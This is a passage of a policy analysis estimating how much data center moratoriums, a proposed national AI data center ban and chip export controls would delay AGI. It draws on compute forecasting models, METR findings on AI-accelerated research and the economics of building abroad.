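Whitfill and colleagues forecast AI progress using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which stays near the past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. On that path, AI completes month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the past trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after spending growth slows.

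Those figures are the gap between an extrapolated trend and one company's budget, not the effect of a policy. A restriction that caused a further delay would therefore push the 50% milestone back from 2033, not from 2029.

The trend has also sped up. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, time horizon doubled about every 3.5 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an article on METR's updated figures. Frontier training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, so something other than faster growth in training compute must have sped up progress. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the speed-up coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning (training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success), models that reason at length before answering, and more inference compute. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed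 no speed-up. The cause may still be something a chip shortage would limit, such as inference compute, which Whitfill and colleagues exclude from their count of compute.

### Why two years make so much difference

The AI Futures Model, built by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts how quickly AI will take over AI research, taking into account compute and both human and AI labor. In 2026, a member of the group ran an unreleased version in which training and experiment compute stop growing on a chosen date, using the settings preferred by the group's Daniel Kokotajlo. Its milestones are the Automated Coder, an AI that can take over an AI company's coding work, and superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at intellectual work.

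| Growth in compute | Automated Coder arrives | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues as expected | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

A simplified version of the model's arithmetic explains most of this. It combines everything that contributes to better algorithms into one quantity, research effort. From interviews and surveys, the team estimates that ten times as much experiment compute multiplies research effort by about 2.5. A hundred times as much coding labor would only double it, or triple it with a generous allowance for other kinds of research work.

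Experiment compute is growing about threefold a year, and the team expects this to slow to about twofold by 2030 even without a restriction. Human labor is growing about twofold a year and should slow to 1.5-fold. Growth in compute therefore multiplies research effort by 1.3 to 1.55 a year, while growth in labor multiplies it by only 1.1 to 1.2. With 1.4 and 1.15 as typical values, the share of growth in research effort that comes from compute is:

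log 1.4 / (log 1.4 + log 1.15) ≈ 70%

If experiment compute stops growing, research effort grows only 30% as fast as before, and algorithmic progress eventually slows to 30% of its old rate. The slowdown is gradual because researchers keep the chips they already have and can at first run just as many experiments. Progress slows as the additional chips they expected fail to arrive and the remaining ideas get harder to find with the same equipment. If compute growth stops in 2027, algorithmic progress averages about half its normal speed over the next twelve years.

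Roughly the other half of overall progress comes from larger training runs, which stop growing immediately. With that half gone and the rest slowed by half, progress falls to about a quarter of its normal speed, so the three years of work that remained at the start of 2027 take about twelve years.

If compute growth halts in 2029 instead of 2027, developers have had two more years of growth and hold roughly four to nine times as much experiment compute. They are also only about 14 months from the Automated Coder, so they get most of the way there before the slowdown in algorithmic progress takes full effect. The halt lengthens the wait from 14 months to 26.

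Compute would have to stop growing within weeks to match the 2027 run. Even if Congress banned new data centers nationwide tomorrow, the result would be closer to the 2029 run, because companies would probably still finish the sites they have under construction.

But the later halt is more effective than the one-year delay suggests. It triples the time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence, which delays superintelligence by about three and a half years. The extra years come while AI is taking over AI research, which is when supporters of a slowdown most want time for safety tests. The true effect might be slightly larger, because the model doesn't account for AI speeding up chip design.

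These estimates depend on compute's 70% share, which depends on labor growing slowly. If AI agents multiplied the available coding labor tenfold a year, then by the same arithmetic, labor growth would raise research effort about 1.7-fold a year, and compute's share would fall to 38%. In the full model, however, additional coding labor can't raise research effort more than 15-fold unless compute grows too. The team left both automation and that ceiling out of the simplified arithmetic and guessed that the two omissions roughly cancel out.

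### Can AI labor replace compute in research?

In their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI can't improve its own algorithms faster and faster without additional chips. They acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity". If one is possible, their forecasts hold only until it begins.

A variant of the model also accounts for human researchers. In it, research depends on *E*^(1−α) × *L*^α, where *E* is compute, *L* is labor and α is about 0.67, so labor has twice the weight of compute. Halving the growth of compute still slows the growth of time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff has been growing only about 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than its compute.

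AI labor could grow much faster than that. Suppose AI does all the research, and the research labor that a fixed set of chips can supply grows in proportion to *A* as algorithms improve. With chips fixed, the growth rate of algorithms is then proportional to *A*^(αλ−β). It rises over time only if αλ exceeds β, which requires λ/β above about 1.5. The estimate of 0.95 is well below this, so progress would still slow down on fixed chips, though less sharply than with human staff. But the estimate is for one company and is very uncertain, and a value of 1.6 would mean that progress accelerates with no new chips. The calculation also assumes that labor can substitute for compute without any hard limit, whereas the AI Futures Model includes such a limit.

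In July 2026, Whitfill and METR's Tom Cunningham discussed a newer paper on whether this kind of feedback could sustain itself. In February, their colleague Thomas Kwa had published a simpler, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Model, which predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Both are in METR's *Notes*, a running list of its less polished research.

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much research its AI already does. In a September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November it published a second report with the same title, which measured how often agents finish tasks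 without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

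These are large gains in seven months, and they are a reason to doubt any model that counts only human labor. They aren't evidence that compute matters less, because OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments than before. If agents make experiments easier to design and code, the chips to run them become the scarcer input. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

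A limit on compute also limits AI labor, because AI agents run on chips. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, used a chart in OpenAI's September report to estimate that spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile had doubled in about five weeks to $7,500 a day. A developer whose stock of chips had stopped growing could keep expanding its use of agents at that rate only by making them need less compute or by taking chips away from experiments and paying customers.

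### A speed-up at Anthropic

Some of the strongest evidence that progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

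Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4-fold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redactions extend to METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close Anthropic is to running short of compute for experiments.

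Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 has a plausible explanation that involves much less AI labor. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's speedup was about the same size, so it could have come from Anthropic making the same change in training methods later.

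If METR is right, its finding is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Whitfill and colleagues' model, unless growth in Anthropic's experiment compute sped up while growth in its training compute did not. But Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, so its faster progress isn't evidence that progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips. Faster progress does mean that a given amount of compute leads to AGI sooner, which gives a restriction less time to take effect. In the AI Futures Model, that moves any given halt closer to the one-year result.

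### The fall in pretraining loss

Developers train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, then train it further to reason and carry out tasks. Pretraining loss measures how poorly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's losses going back to GPT-3.5. On OpenAI's scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

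Researchers at METR fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of the 13 models in the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before, so with steady growth in compute, the decline should have slowed.

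A seven-fold change in the slope doesn't mean that AI research became seven times as productive. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the recent slope looks steep partly because the earlier one was nearly flat. Mowshowitz also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. The test set is small, and OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern.

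Another LessWrong contributor, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the drop mostly to a backlog. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it fixed the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use compute that was already available. The steep decline would then be temporary. This account fits the public record at least as well as the explanation that AI did the research.

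The backlog explanation offers little reassurance to anyone hoping to delay AGI by limiting compute. If it is correct, a developer got years of delayed progress from data centers that mostly existed already, and other developers may have similar reserves. If AI was responsible instead, better methods are arriving faster than the modelers assumed. In either case, a ban on new data centers would have prevented little of the 2026 decline. Pachocki expects further declines and thinks a burst of advances in pretraining methods is possible as early as 2027.

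Pretraining loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same general point about loss as a measure of progress, responding to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). OpenAI's loss trend has a sharp break that doesn't appear in its trend on capability indexes. METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use long outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

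Reinforcement learning also needs plenty of compute, so a shortage of chips would slow it, but it gives developers a second way to use the chips they have. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They write for the AI Futures Project, whose model gives compute a large role, and they don't think a slowdown that restricted only pretraining would last.

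### Gains that need few new chips

A shortage of chips also gives developers a reason to use compute more efficiently. Magic, a small AI company, says it focused on efficient methods because it didn't have 100,000 chips. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP, for around $500,000. Magic also reports that with ten times more compute, costing about $4 million, its model predicted text better than any public open base model.

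That is a much larger saving than the 3- to 6-fold a year that researchers usually estimate for algorithmic progress, although Magic took more than a year to achieve it and was catching up with models that others had already shown to be possible. Magic had little compute by the standards of the leading developers, so its result fits poorly with a model in which the growth of experiment compute determines how fast methods improve. But the result doesn't show whether a company with few chips could have found methods that take AI beyond the current frontier.

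Developers can also get better results from an existing model without training a new one. Agent software, sometimes called a harness, lets a model edit files, run programs and check the results, and the same model can score quite differently with different harnesses. Users can write better instructions, supply the right documents, or save directions for recurring tasks. Most of this work is text and ordinary code, so a data center ban would barely affect it.

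Automatic checking shows how such gains work. If a model solves a problem half the time and a program can reliably recognize correct answers, at least one of two independent attempts will succeed 75% of the time, and at least one of three about 88% of the time. The model is the same, but the developer uses two or three times as much compute for inference. This works well in programming and formal mathematics, where computers can check answers, and much less well for open-ended research.

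Some supporters of data center moratoriums accept this argument and see it as a reason to add other measures. One of them guesses that better tools and instructions might make a fixed model two to three times as capable, and that a tenfold gain is less likely. These improvements probably come quickly at first and then level off. Testing them at scale also takes a lot of inference compute, as does running large teams of agents. Such improvements are likely to shorten the delay that a compute limit causes, but there is little evidence that they could replace compute growth for a decade.

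Part of the delay might also disappear when a limit ends. Larsen and colleagues describe how, under a cap on pretraining, researchers keep discovering better methods they aren't allowed to use. If the cap is lifted or a company breaks it, progress can jump back toward where it would have been without the cap. A compute limit would have a similar weakness if researchers tested methods on small models and then applied them in much larger runs once the chips arrived. Larsen and colleagues still favor a cap because they think the benefit of the extra time can outweigh the harm from the later speed-up, especially if governments lift the cap gradually.

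### Compute growth may slow anyway

Estimates of delay also depend on how fast compute would grow without restrictions, and that growth might slow from its current rate. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that it would slow because larger projects take longer. A developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, and building a very large data center with its own power plant takes two to three years. A project of around $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build.

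By one estimate, each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Investors are unlikely to commit to a thousandfold expansion at once, so they wait to see what one stage earns before paying for the next, and longer projects extend that wait. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its value was growing about 2.2-fold a year. Extrapolating that growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but Epoch AI put the date at around 2035.

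Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect could be smaller. xAI built its first Memphis data center in 122 days, companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could pay for a crash program. AI might also speed up design and construction. So far, the growth of compute worldwide has not clearly slowed.

If Epoch AI is right, some restrictions will cause less delay than they seem to, because delays can overlap. Six months of local opposition won't further delay a developer that already has to wait a year for chips from an unfinished factory. A ban would also have less planned construction to stop. But permanently lost compute would take longer to make up. Removing half of all new capacity would cause a delay of nine months at the current rate of growth, and eighteen months at half that rate.

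## How long a delay would a local, statewide or national building ban buy?

Local bans at their present scale probably set back the growth of compute by days. A one-year ban in a single state would probably set it back by hours or weeks, depending on the state, and a one-year national ban could set it back by several months. A delay of years would require a ban that lasted for years, and other countries would have to join it or lose their supply of chips.

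### From lost capacity to lost time

Suppose the world's compute doubles every *D* months and a restriction leaves it short by a share *f*. The total is then 1 − *f* times what it would have been, so it must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*) to reach the level it would otherwise have had. That takes log₂(1/(1 − *f*)) doublings, and the world reaches any given total late by:

delay = *D* × log₂(1/(1 − *f*))

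With Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time, a net loss of 10% costs six weeks. If companies relocate four fifths of the blocked capacity, the 2% that remains costs eight days. (With the older seven-month figure, the delays are one month and six days.)

| Share of the world's new capacity blocked | Delay if nothing is relocated | Delay if four fifths is relocated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 weeks | 8 days |
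| 50% | 9 months | 6 weeks |
| 72% (roughly the American share) | 17 months | 2 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 2½ months |

How much construction moves elsewhere matters more than the size of the ban. A ban that blocks half of all new capacity, four-fifths of which is then built elsewhere, has the same effect as a ban that blocks 10% when none of it is built elsewhere.

The table assumes that the loss recurs every year. A one-time loss causes a shorter delay, which shrinks as more data centers are built. The 2.3 GW that SemiAnalysis expects local moratoriums to delay is about 6% of the 38 GW it expects to open in 2027. Even if all 2.3 GW had been due that year and developers relocated none of it, compute at the end of 2027 would be at most 3.6% lower, because much of it would have been installed before the loss. That is a delay of two weeks, which would shrink to six days a year later and disappear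 once the delayed sites opened.

The right value of *D* also depends on whose compute is being measured. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so it doubled roughly every six months. A company growing that fast makes up a 10% loss in under four weeks.

However, the whole industry may be about to slow down. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) argue that investors had lost confidence in AI before the November stock market crash, which wiped out about $3 trillion. They cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion from it. If *D* rose to 18 months, a 10% loss would cause a delay of almost three months.

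### One state for one year

The best-known estimate for a state ban comes from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. According to Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI but disputes many of the environmental complaints about data centers, Narayanan estimates that a one-year state ban on data centers would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Narayanan assumes that companies build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere, which Masley considers unrealistic. If companies built some of them elsewhere, the delay would be shorter.

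If AI progress falls behind by the same amount of time as compute, the formula implies that a delay of 5 to 10 hours corresponds to a net loss of 0.05% to 0.1% of the world's compute. The world has about 50 million H100-equivalents, so the loss would be 25,000 to 50,000 of them, or 2% to 3% of the Colossus 2 site in Memphis. A loss of this size seems reasonable for a state where little AI construction was going to happen. New York had hardly any data centers when it imposed its pause (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*).

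It would be far too low for Texas. Suppose Texas were due to receive 10% of the world's new AI chips next year (an invented figure, but not an absurd one for the state with the most large AI sites) and banned new installations for that year. If none of those chips were installed elsewhere, the world's stock of AI chips would be 6% smaller at the end of the year than without the ban, a delay of three and a half weeks.

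A Texas ban would probably also cause more relocation than any other state's, because so many developers would be looking for new sites at once. In *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America's Data Centers*, Jamison (2026) expects the November elections to have a similar effect across the country, with some states losing projects to others and developers paying more for worse locations and waiting longer for electricity. Longer waits delay compute, but higher costs do so only if they lead developers to build less.

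### Why AGI might slip by more or less than compute

These figures are all delays in the world's total compute. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a fixed delay in compute delays AI progress equally, but only if the leading developers fall behind along with everyone else. Masley expects restrictions on new data centers mainly to make AI slower and more expensive for its users, while training runs continue at perhaps a dozen large campuses. If so, a six-week delay in compute might barely delay AGI.

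That is plausible for small losses but less so as the losses grow. Developers pay for their chips partly with revenue from customers, so a company that keeps disappointing its customers will eventually have less to spend on research. A long shortage could also scare off investors and slow construction even after the ban ended, which would delay AGI by more than the formula gives.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

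Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York have proposed a national moratorium. The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would ban anyone from beginning or continuing "the construction or upgrading of new or existing artificial intelligence data centers" from the day it became law, so work on half-finished sites would have to stop. The bill lacks the exemptions in New York's order.

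Under the bill, a site counts as an AI data center if it develops or runs AI models "at scale". The bill doesn't define that phrase or set a minimum size for these sites. A site also counts if its capacity is above 20 MW and it either delivers at least 20 kW to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling on the hardware. Adjoining sites under common control count as one, so a company couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting a campus into 19 MW pieces.

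In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge objects that many ordinary cloud data centers also meet the second definition. Purser puts AI at only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025. If the aim is to delay AGI, this breadth raises the ban's economic cost without adding much delay. It might add a little, since companies could otherwise build ordinary data centers and fill them with AI chips later.

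The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress had passed laws that ensure all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies are in place to prevent job losses.
- Any data center built afterward doesn't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, gets no subsidy, creates union jobs, and has the consent of the communities it affects.

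One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium, so Congress could meet every other condition and still leave the ban in place. None of the conditions limits how much compute anyone may have. Once the ban ended, companies could build as fast as local communities allowed.

The Department of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, including its energy use, water use and wages. The reports wouldn't be required to include the number of chips. The department could also inspect sites and issue subpoenas.

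The bill's final section may matter more for AGI than the building ban. It would prohibit exports of chips, and computers and networking equipment containing them, for use in AI data centers or for training and running AI at scale. The prohibition would apply to any country without laws comparable to those Congress must pass to end the moratorium, which at present is presumably every country.

If fully enforced, this rule would come close to a worldwide halt. American companies design nearly all the leading AI chips, and China is the only other large producer. *The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, projects that China's AI chip output in 2026 will be only 1% to 2% of America's. But TSMC makes most of the American designs in Taiwan, so the Commerce Department would have to apply the rule to chips that never enter the United States.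 It already does this for some sales to China, but Purser doubts that it makes sense to withhold chips from allies over priorities such as American labor standards.

The clause would also let a country that passed comparable laws import chips immediately, even while the moratorium continued in the United States. Developers would then have an obvious place to build.

Neither version of the bill is close to becoming law. When Sanders introduced the Senate bill on March 25, 2026, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. Both bills were still in committee in August, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan's pages *US SB4214* (2026) and *Artificial Intelligence Data Center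 Moratorium Act* (2026).

The bill's prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers. On November 17, a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass it (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). The group included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that sets the terms of House debate. In June, Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the House bill, had called for national action (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

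Both bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump's administration wants more data centers, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Unless Trump changes course, a national moratorium probably can't become law before 2029.

### Unfinished sites and old buildings

Local and state moratoriums don't slow projects already under construction, as Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* points out. If a one-year national ban also exempted those projects, developers could spend the year arranging power and ordering equipment so they could build once it ended. The ban might then delay construction by much less than a year, and some sites might not be delayed at all.

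The Sanders bill would stop construction at unfinished sites, so its effect would begin almost immediately. This is probably the most important difference between the bill and the restrictions states and counties have adopted. Sponsors might drop this provision to win votes, since companies would have billions of dollars tied up in half-built campuses.

Under either kind of ban, operators might still put new chips in old buildings. From Nvidia's A100 to its B200, computation per watt rose about 1.3-fold a year. If the industry's power supply stopped growing and operators replaced every chip within three years, compute would rise about 2.3-fold, compared with almost 16-fold without a ban.

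Replacing chips would turn a complete halt into a severe slowdown, with compute doubling every two and a half years at best. Operators normally keep their equipment for three to six years, and some older buildings couldn't cool the newest racks without major work.

The bill doesn't define "upgrading", so it's unclear whether companies could still put new chips in existing data centers. Its definition of a data center includes the server racks, so replacing them with better ones would probably count as upgrading. However, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) describes the ban as covering the "expansion" of existing data centers. A company could argue that installing new chips in the same building, on the same power supply, isn't expansion.

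### Taking compute from others

The leading developers could also get a larger share of the compute that exists. Epoch AI estimates how much each of five American developers was using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
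| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI mostly estimates their holdings from their power capacity and spending. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because both companies have enormous fleets of chips, and it isn't clear what share goes to their AI labs.

Together the five had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 40% to 50% of the 12 to 16 million that were running. If they took over all the rest, their compute would roughly double or slightly more than double. At the rate the world's compute is growing, that increase would make up for nine to twelve months without any new chips. A single developer could grow by a larger factor. OpenAI, with 11% to 15% of the total, could in principle expand its compute seven- to ninefold, although most of the added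 chips would have to come from its rivals and from companies that have their own uses for them.

SpaceXAI already rents Anthropic and Google part of the data centers it built for its own models. But Google and Meta won't readily give up the systems that choose their advertisements, because advertising pays for much of their AI research.

Developers could also get more compute for research by diverting it from serving customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Moving all of its compute to research would double its research compute, the equivalent of six months of growth at its recent pace. That would also end the company's revenue, so in practice OpenAI might move a tenth or a fifth.

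A developer can use these reserves only once, and after that it falls behind at the same rate as everyone else. The reserves could offset most of the delay from a short ban but only a small part of the delay from a long one.

### Building abroad

When Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, construction continued in the countries around it. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have together committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Purser expects an American moratorium to have the same result. Singapore is a weak precedent, though, because replacing one city's growth is easier than replacing the growth of the country with most of the world's AI compute.

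*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) provides a better basis for judging how readily companies would leave. It models the finances of a hypothetical 100 MW data center over twelve years in each of ten countries, including construction, chips, electricity, taxes and the time it takes to start operating. In the United States, such a data center is worth about $10 billion over its life. Each year of delay reduces that value by about $550 million, or 5.5%, which is more than the $441 million lost if the price of electricity doubles.

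Location itself makes little difference to the return, because most of the upfront cost is computing equipment, whose price is about the same everywhere. The United Arab Emirates ranks first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, mainly because developers there need 22 months to get from project approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States. The same process takes 34 months in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

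If American projects take one year longer, the United States falls from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. On these figures, a company that expected a moratorium to last just a year would do better to build in any of those four countries than to wait. If it didn't know when the moratorium would end, as under the Sanders bill, it would have even more reason to build abroad.

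The war with Iran makes the UAE's lead fragile, and Iran has publicly threatened AI sites there, including OpenAI's. In the model, a six-month delay and the added costs of war would leave returns in the UAE 1.7% below those in the United States, and a longer conflict would leave them 7.8% below. A company that couldn't build in the United States at all might accept either return.

The model can't show how much capacity these countries could add. It compares the profits from one medium-sized data center, but frontier developers now want campuses at least ten times as large. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute. Purser cites a projection that capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW over five years, a small fraction of what SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027 alone.

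Those plans would grow if American demand suddenly moved abroad, and developers could send some of the transformers and turbines they had ordered for American sites there too. But the build times still apply, and they don't include finding land and getting planning permission. For the first two years of a ban, relocation would therefore mostly be limited to sites already under way in other countries. After that, it could replace a growing part of the loss, unless the export clause kept the chips out.

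### Months or years

Some people who share Sanders's fear of superintelligence still expect little from the bill. One critic guesses that even a year's freeze on construction would delay frontier AI by only months, because existing data centers would keep running and companies would use the time to do better research with the chips they had. This guess seems to contradict the runs of the AI Futures Model, in which a halt to compute growth delays the Automated Coder by one to nine years.

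The two sides are describing different bans. The table below assumes that, without a ban, the stock of compute would grow 2.5-fold a year, as before, and the United States would receive 72% of new chips. Under a ban, it assumes that growth elsewhere continues, work on unfinished sites stops at once, and nobody upgrades old sites.

| Who stops building | World compute is behind by, after a 1-year ban | After a 3-year ban |
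|---|---|---|
| The United States, with half of the lost capacity built abroad | 3 months | 5 months |
| The United States, with nothing built abroad | 7 months | 15 months |
| Every country | 12 months | 36 months |

The critic's estimate of "months" is about right for a one-year American ban, though it may overstate the delay to AGI. After such a ban, the world would have 57% of the compute it would otherwise have had, if nothing were built abroad. Five leading developers that had expected to hold 45% of the total could still get that amount of compute by raising their share to 79%. This would be very expensive and they would probably fall short, but their delay could still be less than seven months.

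After three years this would no longer be possible, because the world would have about a third of the compute it would otherwise have had. That is less than the five developers alone had expected to use.

The delay from a short ban also shrinks after the ban ends. If installations immediately returned to their old path, the seven-month delay would shrink to two and a half months after one year and to one month after two. It could shrink faster if TSMC had kept making chips during the ban and they were waiting in warehouses. It would shrink more slowly if developers had to restart construction from nothing.

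On these assumptions, an American ban alone would put the world at most about 17 months behind, however long it lasted, because the other 28% of construction would keep growing at the old rate. If every country stopped building, each month of the ban would add a month of delay. The AI Futures Model runs, in which a leading developer's compute stops growing and never resumes, are closer to this worldwide case. They rule out buying a larger share of compute, replacing old chips and building abroad. An American ban would produce those conditions only if the export clause worked.

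Whether other countries join also determines who is ahead when the ban ends. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the US share of the world's advanced AI computing clusters at about 75% in 2025 and China's at 14%. If American compute froze while China's grew 2.5-fold a year, China would catch up in a little under two years. China can't come near that rate with the chips it makes itself, so it would need to import chips or use data centers in other countries. A moratorium without export controls would free many chips for both. Masley, who expects state bans to achieve almost nothing, thinks a national moratorium with strict export controls on China might be good policy.

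The Sanders bill could stop construction indefinitely. The critics assume that Congress would repeal it within a year or so under pressure from AI companies, investors and the military. This political forecast may be right, but someone who expects the ban to survive should expect a much longer delay.

The likely starting date suggests a shorter delay. A moratorium that took effect in 2029 would resemble the AI Futures Model's later run, in which even a permanent halt delays the Automated Coder by only about a year, though it delays superintelligence by more.

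## Do chip export controls slow AI overall, or only the countries they target?

The export clause in the Sanders bill would extend a stricter form of the current US controls on China to almost every country. The current controls have limited how much compute Chinese companies can get, but they probably haven't slowed AI as a whole, because when Nvidia can't sell a chip to a Chinese company, it can usually sell it to someone else. Controls on chipmaking machines can reduce the number of chips in the world, though the reduction so far has probably caused only weeks of delay. For anyone who wants to delay AGI, the controls matter more for their effect on how long the United States could slow down before China caught up.

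### What the controls cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which products need an export license and how to review applications. It refuses nearly all applications under a "presumption of denial", but under case-by-case review, an exporter that meets the conditions has a real chance of approval. BIS also claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, including TSMC's chips.

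The main test for chips is total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800.

The first broad rules, in October 2022, covered advanced chips, supercomputers and the manufacture of advanced semiconductors, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened them a year later. It revised the equipment rules in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), and it blocked chip sales to companies headquartered in China wherever their data centers were. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent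 Rules* describes the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry, and slowing AI in general has never been a stated goal.

China can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, but it can still buy some of the older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. A pending bill, the MATCH Act, would ban exports of ASML's immersion machines, the most advanced of the older type. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year.

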